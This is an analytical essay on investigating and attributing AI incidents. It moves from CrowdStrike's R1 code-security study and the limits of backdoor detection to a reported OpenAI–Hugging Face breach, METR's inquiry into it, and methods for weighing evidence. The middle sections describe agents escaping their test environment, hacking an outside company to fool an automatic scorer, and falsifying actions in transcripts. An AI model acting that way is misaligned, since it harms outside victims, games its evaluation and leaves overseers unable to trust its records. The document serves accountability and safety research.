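With no such mention, R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time. When the instructions stated that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of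 cases, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

How many prompts does it take to tell 19 per cent from 27.2? The usual formula for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power"). With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.19 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.272, the sum in square brackets is 0.352 and the squared difference is 0.00672, so *n* is about 411.

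CrowdStrike ran each of 50 tasks five times, giving 250 answers for each wording. With two groups of that size, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 59 per cent. CrowdStrike also tried 121 wordings. Even if none of them had any effect, the highest of 120 rates would typically be about 25 per cent by chance. If CrowdStrike picked out the Tibet figure because it was high, the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

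The evidence for the broader pattern is stronger. The list of wordings suggests that each political phrase appeared in 12 settings, which would give about 3,000 answers for "based in Tibet" across all of them. The pattern is also unlikely to match the subjects that Beijing censors by luck alone. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but its article doesn't give the tests it used.

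Another language model graded the code. A human checked 85 of its grades, and the model had identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real difference rather than create one. But the grader might be biased if it could see the word "Tibet", and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the word. The article also doesn't give the Western models' flaw rates for the same political phrases, which is the control a sceptic would most want.

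CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This result is useful, but it is not an independent replication because the same team used the same method. A second laboratory could do one cheaply by choosing two or three phrases in advance, writing several hundred new tasks, hiding the phrases from the grader and running American models alongside R1.

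### Why a higher flaw rate doesn't show intent

A replication would show that the effect exists, but not that anyone at DeepSeek intended it. CrowdStrike itself thought the company probably hadn't trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line had taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this spilled over into the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

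FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, went further, writing that Chinese models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line — they act on it" and linking CrowdStrike's study to the threat of cyber espionage. The study doesn't support that link. In one of its examples, R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid in the programming language it was meant for. A saboteur would want code that works, so that the victim installs it.

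Repeated use of the same flaw in otherwise sound code, in a form that an outsider could exploit, would point more towards design. Internal documents or training data that rewarded such flaws would be much stronger evidence. A general decline in quality fits an accident better. CrowdStrike also tried the phrase "run by the Islamic State", and the result would help distinguish design from accident. If that phrase raised the flaw rate as much as "run by Uyghurs" did, R1 would seem to write worse code for any group that it associates with something bad.

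### Looking for a backdoor

CrowdStrike found its effect because it could guess where to look. Its researchers wrote that political biases were "easy to anticipate and thus prove". Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody would anticipate. A five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, and a laboratory testing a billion every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

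Hundreds of clean answers limit how often a model can be misbehaving on prompts like those in the test, but they can't rule out misbehavior on a prompt that only the attacker knows. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions no practical amount of questioning will find it. To find the trigger, a tester would have to forge a digital signature.

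Access to the weights helps because investigators can look inside the model as well as question it, but no method can yet certify that a large language model is free of hidden harmful behavior. Hartford suggests running DeepSeek at home and watching the network traffic. That is a good test of whether the software sends data to China, which a file of weights can't do by itself. The test would not detect a model that writes bad code on a hidden cue, or an agent that misuses the tools its owner gave it.

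Just Security lists "the presence of backdoors" among the things that testers can measure. Testers can confirm a backdoor once they have found its trigger, and anyone with the weights can then repeat the demonstration, but they can't prove that a model has none, whether it is Chinese or American. A rule that bars a model until its developer proves it has no backdoor would exclude every model, so a government that applied the rule only to foreign models would be restricting them for some other reason. A laboratory that finds no backdoor should publish which triggers it tried and how many backdoors planted for testing it caught with the same methods.

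## Investigating an incident inside an AI company

To establish what an AI company's agents did on a particular weekend, investigators need access to the logs from that weekend, the version of the model that was running and the staff who were on duty. If the model is closed, the respondent controls all three. Further tests of the model can't replace this evidence.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

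In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sealed environment, worked together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. It had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but didn't know which model powered the agents. It thought somebody might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, and nothing in its announcement suggested an accident. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

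OpenAI did not yet know it was involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on its research systems. While investigating this on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies then compared their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These matches are strong evidence for attribution because each company had collected its traces before the comparison. A forger would have had to plant matching traces at both companies. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

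If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, so suspicion might have fallen on OpenAI eventually. But an outsider could have hijacked the server, or an employee could have misused it. American investigators could have sought a court order for OpenAI's records. In the meantime, many people would probably have blamed criminals or a foreign state, and some would have suspected a Chinese open-weight model.

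If the agents had belonged to a company in Shanghai, no American court could have forced it to produce the logs. Washington might well have alleged a state attack, and Beijing would have denied it. The company could have truthfully said that nobody ordered its agents to do this, but that would have sounded like an excuse because the evidence was in its own logs. An American company whose agents broke into a Chinese website would meet the same disbelief in Beijing. A respondent that is telling the truth about an accident therefore needs its rivals to be able to check the logs, and needs this at least as much as the accuser does.

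Some victims never notice an attack. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its test records and found three incidents in which Claude had affected outside organisations. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. One commentary, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, argues that the world knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because OpenAI's agents hit another company. Anthropic's disclosures show that a developer can report cases its victims missed, but Anthropic began this search two days after OpenAI's announcement.

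In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that security staff had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test on 27 June and found agents using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to that server. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These admissions are believable because they go against OpenAI's interest, though they may be incomplete. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the main findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

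### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI also let in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their findings appeared the same day as OpenAI's, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the data. They could read the logs only on the premises, and in several footnotes they say they could not confirm a detail because they had already left.

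OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would address seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and any attempts at concealment. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had responded. It also excluded the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

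OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some figures about the size of its experiments. METR said at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

Such a declaration tells readers whether a gap matters, even if they can't see what is missing, and it puts the investigators' reputation at stake. METR's declarations are not always favorable to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not about an incident, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed in general terms what METR couldn't discuss.

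The investigators were also under pressure because they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out, within hours of contacting one another, how to produce the answers. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 cited an interest in the scorer, but 89 also hoped to find solutions or other agents' work. An AI tool sorted these reasons and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, so the ranking of motives is tentative.

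OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt. According to METR, the prompt told each agent to solve its task in one specified way and warned that any other way would fail. This description, from people who do not work at OpenAI, is some of the best public evidence that nobody there ordered the attack.

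The investigators' most useful contribution was a test of whether OpenAI had shown them enough. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They took a random sample of messages between agents and looked for each sender's transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the sender's transcript for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them, so the investigators had been working with a minority of the evidence.

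OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they identified the likely sender of 99 out of 100 messages. With only one miss, they could be 95 per cent confident that agents missing from the set sent less than about 5 per cent of the messages.

Other investigators can copy this method wherever a company keeps two records of the same events for different purposes, since each record should account for what appears in the other. But OpenAI supplied both records here, and a company that deleted the same agent from both would pass the test.

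### What they could not check

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI encrypted the model after the incident, which was a sensible precaution but prevented the investigators from running it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A company in this position can publish a hash of the stored weights so that later investigators can check that they have received the same model.

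Even with the model, they could not have replayed the event, because its course depended on chance contacts among hundreds of agents and on the state of two companies' computers that week.

The agents had also falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more ambitious falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server that held them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they could not rule it out. A chain of custody is hard to keep when the agents under investigation are running inside the system that holds the records.

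Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the three investigators left most of the reading to AI tools. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart. It also described one plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

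The findings would have been more reliable if another developer's model had also read the logs. OpenAI would be reluctant to send its logs to a competitor, but it could keep them on its own machines by running an open-weight model there, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

### Was it independent?

Critics said the team was too small, the scope too narrow and OpenAI's control too great. Some refused to call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI chose the period to be examined, could cut the text and could decline to invite the investigators back. They noted that the agents had begun using message boards in May, well before the week the records covered. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned this, or at least protested.

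Defenders answered that without the investigation there would be only OpenAI's account. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators published those gaps in detail, which is unusual in work that a company can edit. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent", though it has an interest in being invited again.

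The critics are right about the terms, but those terms weaken some findings more than others. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved between 8 and 13 July, because the messages and the transcripts support each other. But it provides no evidence that OpenAI handled the incident well, because nobody asked the investigators to examine that. A company overstates the findings of such a report if it cites them as a general clearance.

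METR had already proposed a fuller inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing each investigation. The investigators would ask what the agents were trying to do, whether the agents deceived people and whether they might have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's remedy addressed it.

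| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | A little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board that week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
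| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

METR would also like developers to retrain models without particular parts of the data, to see which part caused the behaviour. This would give strong evidence of the cause but be very expensive for a large model. METR suggests a short first inquiry when the public needs basic facts quickly.

Anthropic agreed to better terms when it later asked METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents: an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees could share confidential information. But this inquiry was also voluntary for the company, and because METR is an American organisation examining an American company, the Chinese government has no particular reason to accept its findings.

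Aviation offers a model for investigations that involve rivals. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that built it can take part. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, Chinese officials led the inquiry, and the American safety board helped them read the cockpit voice recorder in its Washington laboratory. China had still not published a full explanation three years later, so shared access did not guarantee openness. But both countries had agreed on the rules before the crash, and every airliner of that kind already carried recorders.

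### Committing to a log

A Chinese inspector is unlikely to get six days in OpenAI's offices, as is an American in Moonshot AI's. Cryptography could let a company prove a few facts about its records while keeping the rest secret. The simplest method is for the company to commit to a log by publishing its cryptographic fingerprint when the log is made, before anyone knows which entries will matter.

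Suppose a company closes its log every six hours. To each file it adds a long random number, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing them and hashing the guesses. It then computes the hash of each file. Real hashes are much longer than these invented ones:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am | 7f3a |
| 6 am to noon | c210 |
| Noon to 6 pm | 09be |
| 6 pm to midnight | e45d |

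The company hashes the first two values together and gets 5a91. It does the same with the last two and gets d3c7. It then hashes 5a91 and d3c7 together and gets 81f6. It publishes only 81f6, in a place where it can't change the value later, such as a newspaper or a register in a neutral country.

A month later, an inspector asks what happened that afternoon. The company hands over the file for noon to 6 pm, its random number, and the two values e45d and 5a91, but keeps the other three files secret. The inspector hashes the file with its random number and gets 09be, combines this with e45d to get d3c7, and combines 5a91 with d3c7 to get 81f6, which matches the value the company published. If the company had changed even a comma in the file since then, the inspector would almost certainly have gotten a different result.

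Computer scientists call this a Merkle tree, after its inventor, Ralph Merkle. Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. If Anthropic had committed to all 481 million transcripts it scanned, an inspector could check any one of them with 29 extra hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

Companies could start doing this now. Web browsers already rely on public logs with the same structure to expose fraudulent website certificates. AI developers would still have to agree on what to log, how often to publish and who should hold the published values.

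Daily commitments could have settled one of the investigators' doubts at OpenAI. If a machine that the agents couldn't reach had published a value every evening, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the messages of 8 to 13 July before OpenAI copied them on 20 July.

But a commitment cannot show that a log is true or complete. If an agent falsifies an entry before the company computes the hash, the hash will show only that the false entry hasn't changed since. If a company switches off logging or runs its agents on undeclared machines, there will be no missing file to reveal this. A company can also refuse to open a file, though everyone will see that it refused. To find events that the company didn't log, an inspector needs outside records, such as the victim's logs, a cloud provider's bills or a network operator's traffic data.

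### Comparing evidence with a rival

OpenAI and Hugging Face found the match on 20 July because they were willing to talk to each other. Rivals could make the same comparison using private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the rest. Google has used a version of it to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords.

In a dispute, the victim would enter the credentials that its attacker had stolen, and the suspected developer would enter every credential in its agents' logs. These credentials are long random strings, so even one match would be very hard to explain as coincidence. A lack of matches would prove little, because a guilty developer could leave credentials out. The lack of matches would be stronger evidence if the developer had committed to its logs before the attack and could show that it had drawn its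 list from all of them.

### Hardware records and proofs of what ran

A log commitment does not show which model produced the log. Some AI chips can help through attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key it holds to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Nvidia has offered a version of this since the H100. In principle, a company could use these signed statements to prove that a particular model was running on a particular day without revealing the model's weights.

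Manufacturers designed the feature mainly to protect customers who rent computers from someone else. In a dispute between states, the suspect owns the computers and can take them apart. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. With those keys they could forge the signed statements, and they showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection. A Chinese inspector would have another reason for doubt, because an American company makes the chips and controls the keys.

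Two reports from 2025 assess how close such methods are to use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached from outside, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually combine these to check each other's compliance, but that some of the technology has yet to be built or seriously tested against attack. Ben Harack and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finding that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances.

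Both reports concern agreements for states to prepare in advance, and neither offers a way to recover evidence from a company that had not installed the necessary equipment before an incident. External devices look more promising than chip features for rivals because engineers from both countries could build and inspect them together, but they too would have to be installed beforehand.

The most ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a sceptic that a calculation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it. A company could commit to its model's weights and later prove that this model produced a certain output from a certain input. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described zkLLM, a system that could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Kimi K3 has more than two hundred times as many parameters, and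 an agent's transcript can require many thousands of passes. At that speed, nobody could have proved all the activity of 700 agents.

An inspector can save work by checking only a sample. The company commits to its inputs, its outputs and the random choices the model made. The inspector picks a few of them, and a sealed computer that both sides trust runs the model again and reports only whether the results agree. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest rerun can diverge from the original. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, which gives a dishonest company some room to cheat.

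Even a perfect proof of this sort shows only that a model produced a text. To learn what the text did to another company's server, and whether a manager wanted that result, investigators still need the victim's records and interviews with the developer's staff. OpenAI's researchers could talk to METR because their employer allowed it. An employee who took the same information to a rival government could go to prison in either country. A witness would therefore need a protected way to reach a neutral body, which the two governments would have to set up before an incident.

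## Deciding how much proof is enough

An investigation of an AI incident usually turns up several pieces of evidence, such as server traces, a test result and a denial, none of which is likely to settle the matter alone. Anyone who has to respond needs to judge from all of it how likely the claim is to be true, and then decide whether that is likely enough to justify the response they have in mind.

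### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 20 to 80, which is 1 to 4, or 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 give 3/4, or 75 per cent.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If investigators would find a certain trace in 70 per cent of true cases and 10 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 7. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, while a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. The rule for updating, known as Bayes' rule, is

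new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An analyst with several pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by each piece's likelihood ratio in turn. Each ratio has to allow for what the earlier pieces have shown. If two newspapers repeat the same official's briefing, the second report has a ratio of about 1.

### A break-in at a port

Suppose someone breaks into the company that runs state A's largest port. Before anyone has named a culprit, an observer in a third country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the intruder was an AI agent from a particular laboratory in state B, because only a few developers have agents that could do it. The figures in this case are invented.

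State A's government then accuses the laboratory. The two states are rivals, so the government might well have done this with little evidence. The observer guesses that the government would make the accusation in 60 per cent of cases if it were true and in 30 per cent if it were false, which gives a ratio of 2.

Two cybersecurity firms from neutral countries examine the port operator's disks and network records, and each finds traces leading to servers that the laboratory rents. This is much stronger evidence, but somebody could have hijacked those servers or planted the traces, so the observer gives it a ratio of 7.

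Next, a tester runs the laboratory's model on a copy of the port's network, and the network breaks in the same way. Many other models would also break it that way, so the ratio is only 2. Finally, the laboratory denies everything. Guilty laboratories deny charges almost as often as innocent ones, so the denial gets a ratio of 0.96.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
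| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| State A's accusation | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Traces confirmed by two neutral firms | 7 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Same behaviour reproduced in the model | 2 | 7 | 87.5% |
| The laboratory's denial | 0.96 | 6.72 | 87% |

Now suppose that the two firms never saw the port operator's disks and only reread extracts that state A's intelligence service had prepared. They could have caught a mistake in the analysis, but they could not have noticed records that the service had left out or altered. The observer therefore cuts their ratio from 7 to 2, and the final probability that the accusation is true falls from 87 per cent to 66, although the firms' conclusion is the same. A reader who learns that "two independent firms confirmed" an AI incident should therefore find out who supplied their data.

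### How far the answer moves

Every number in the calculation is a judgement, and reasonable people would choose different ones. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as in the first version, where the firms had the disks.

| Change | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Start at 10 per cent | 75% |
| Start at 50 per cent | 96% |
| Ignore the accusation, or ignore the test of the model | 77% |
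| Give the firms' findings a ratio of 3 | 74% |
| Give the firms' findings a ratio of 20 | 95% |

The honest summary is "probably true, perhaps very probably", and nobody should quote the 87 per cent as if it were a measurement.

The gap grows when someone changes all the inputs in the same direction. A sceptic in state B might start at 10 per cent, ignore the accusation, and give the firms' findings a ratio of 3 and the model test 1.5, ending at 32 per cent. An ally of state A who starts at 33 per cent and gives the accusation, the findings and the test ratios of 3, 15 and 3 ends at 98 per cent. The calculation can't reconcile these two, but it does show where they disagree. They differ most over the firms' findings, where one ratio is five times the other. They could narrow that difference by choosing a firm together and giving it the disks.

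The 87 per cent also applies only to the claim that the laboratory's agent broke in. If the observer puts the chance that state B's government ordered such a break-in at one in four, the probability of a state attack is about 22 per cent. And if the laboratory's model is open-weight, reproducing the behaviour doesn't help distinguish the laboratory from a stranger who downloaded the model.

### Which words stand for numbers

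Governments seldom publish percentages. They use words, and only some of these have an agreed numerical meaning. The clearest rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203. (ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the American spy agencies.) When analysts at those agencies express a likelihood in words, they must choose from a fixed list:

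| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the charge against the laboratory is "very likely" if the firms had the disks and "likely" if they only reread extracts. The scale also helps interpret the three American agencies' finding that Chinese distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies used "likely" in the directive's sense, they were allowing a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the Chinese government did not know, which few readers would have guessed from the headlines.

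The phrase "high confidence" describes the basis for a judgement, including how many sources the analysts had and how good they were, rather than the judgement's probability. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. To keep confidence and likelihood separate, ODNI's directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. But the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, found that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so analysts and agencies use them inconsistently. Anthropic, which isn't bound by the directive, said it was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers it caught in 2025, but readers can't convert that phrase into a probability.

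### What legal standards require

Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, describe four standards of proof. The four authors, two from Chinese universities and two from European ones, wrote separately where they could not agree. From lowest to highest, the standards are:

- prima facie evidence, which is only indicative but is enough unless the other side rebuts it;
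- preponderance of evidence, which outweighs the evidence on the other side;
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes the claim highly probable;
- proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Preponderance is the only standard that translates directly into a number, which is anything above 50 per cent. Courts have refused to set figures for the others. When the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges around 1980, their answers averaged about 75 per cent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt. These averages are only a rough guide because individual judges differed widely.

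The OPCW's investigators apply a standard of **reasonable grounds** when they name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In their first report, on three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, they said they need enough reliable information, consistent with whatever else they know, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved (OPCW, 2020). They liken this to "reasonable suspicion" and to what the International Criminal Court requires for an arrest warrant. It is enough to justify a prosecution but would not secure a conviction. McCauliff's judges put reasonable suspicion at only about 30 per cent.

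A finding made under a low standard of proof can rest on strong evidence. For its report on Douma, the OPCW (2023) reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. The investigators still announced "reasonable grounds", the phrase they would have used for a much weaker case. The phrase means that the evidence passed a minimum, but not by how much. Reading the Douma finding as either mere suspicion or proof beyond reasonable doubt is therefore a mistake.

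The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, requires **fully conclusive** evidence for the gravest charges. Bosnia had accused Serbia of committing genocide during the war of the 1990s. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges applied this standard both to whether genocide had occurred and to who was responsible for it. They found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had given those forces considerable military and financial support, but the judges did not find it proved that the massacre was Serbia's own act.

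For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish the genocide, the judges required "a high level of certainty", and this charge succeeded. An accuser in an AI incident can also make a lesser charge. In the port case, the claim that "the laboratory failed to control its agent" needs less proof than the claim that "state B attacked our port", and it may be enough to get the problem fixed.

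Lawyers disagree about whether "fully conclusive" is a separate standard. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that such phrases may be different wordings of the ordinary standards. In a Lund University thesis, Amanda Bills found that the court adapts its approach to the context and uses stricter language for grave allegations. Neither source gives a reason to attach a particular percentage to "fully conclusive".

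### When the respondent holds the evidence

A strict standard of proof would be unfair to an accuser if the respondent could defeat any charge by withholding its records. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first case. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in the Albanian waters of the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions.

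The International Court of Justice rejected this charge in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) because so grave an accusation required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". It also ruled that a state's control of its waters does not prove that it knew what happened there, and does not oblige it to prove its innocence. But because that control often prevents a victim from getting direct proof, the court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

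On that basis they considered whether Albania had at least known about the mines:

- Albania was watching the channel closely. It had fired towards British cruisers that May, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement.
- The court's experts calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, within about 500 metres of the coast.
- The experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night. Observers heard it 1,800 metres away and saw it at 570 metres.
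- After Britain swept the channel in November, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry.

The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible because it had warned no one.

An AI laboratory controls its logs as completely as Albania controlled its coast, so similar inferences seem fair, although control is weaker evidence of knowledge in the laboratory's case. Albania's lookouts could hardly have missed the minelayers, whereas OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. To show that a laboratory knew what its agent was doing, an accuser therefore needs evidence about the laboratory's monitoring, such as a record that staff opened an alert.

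Refusing to cooperate is weaker evidence still. The OPCW's investigators drew no inference from Syria's refusal to help them, a cautious choice that gave Syria one less reason to dispute the report. An observer who is not writing an official finding can give a refusal a little weight. If 90 per cent of guilty laboratories would refuse to open their logs, and 60 per cent of innocent ones would also refuse, to protect trade secrets, then a refusal is 1.5 times as likely from a guilty laboratory as from an innocent one. In the port case, this raises the probability from 87 to 91 per cent.

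Some writers would go further and make the state whose computers launched an attack prove that it was not responsible. Chen and colleagues, who include both Chinese and European writers, found no basis for this in current law. They disagree about evidence that an accuser obtained illegally, for instance by hacking into the laboratory. The two Chinese writers argue that a state should not base a public accusation on such evidence. The Europeans reply that using it does not make a correct finding wrong, though the accuser must answer separately for the hacking. The likelihood ratio supports the Europeans on whether the finding is true, because genuine logs are equally informative whether or not they were stolen. But a hacker who could copy the logs may also have been able to change them, and the respondent will certainly raise this objection.

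### Matching the proof to the act

Courts won't rule on most AI incident claims, so governments have to choose their own standard of proof. Chen and colleagues report that most lawyers favour a sliding scale, where harsher responses need stronger proof. The European authors think that international law sets no particular standard outside the courts and that a state acts at its own risk. The Chinese authors want a minimum threshold but aren't sure that anyone can define it. Governments have been no more precise. Germany, for example, requires "a sufficient level of confidence" before it attributes an attack but doesn't say what level is sufficient.

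When one state breaks international law, the victim may take countermeasures to make it stop. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling the other state's servers. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, notes that a state which takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law itself, even if its mistake was reasonable. Jeremy Davis, in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, argues that this in effect requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. He points out that the law is more forgiving of mistakes in self-defence, although self-defence can involve much more violence, and proposes reversing the two standards.

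The costs of being wrong offer a more exact way to set the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false claim, and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. Someone who acts has an expected loss from error of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the claim may be false. Someone who does nothing has an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

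*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*)

*M* should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If sanctions would not stop further break-ins, the damage from those break-ins is no argument for sanctions.

The first option is a warning, in which state A tells its other ports to change their passwords and block certain addresses. If the claim is false, this wastes $1 million of staff time. If the claim is true and nobody warns the ports, a second break-in costs $19 million. The threshold for sending the warning is therefore 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. The observer's initial estimate was already 20 per cent, so state A should send the warning before the neutral firms begin.

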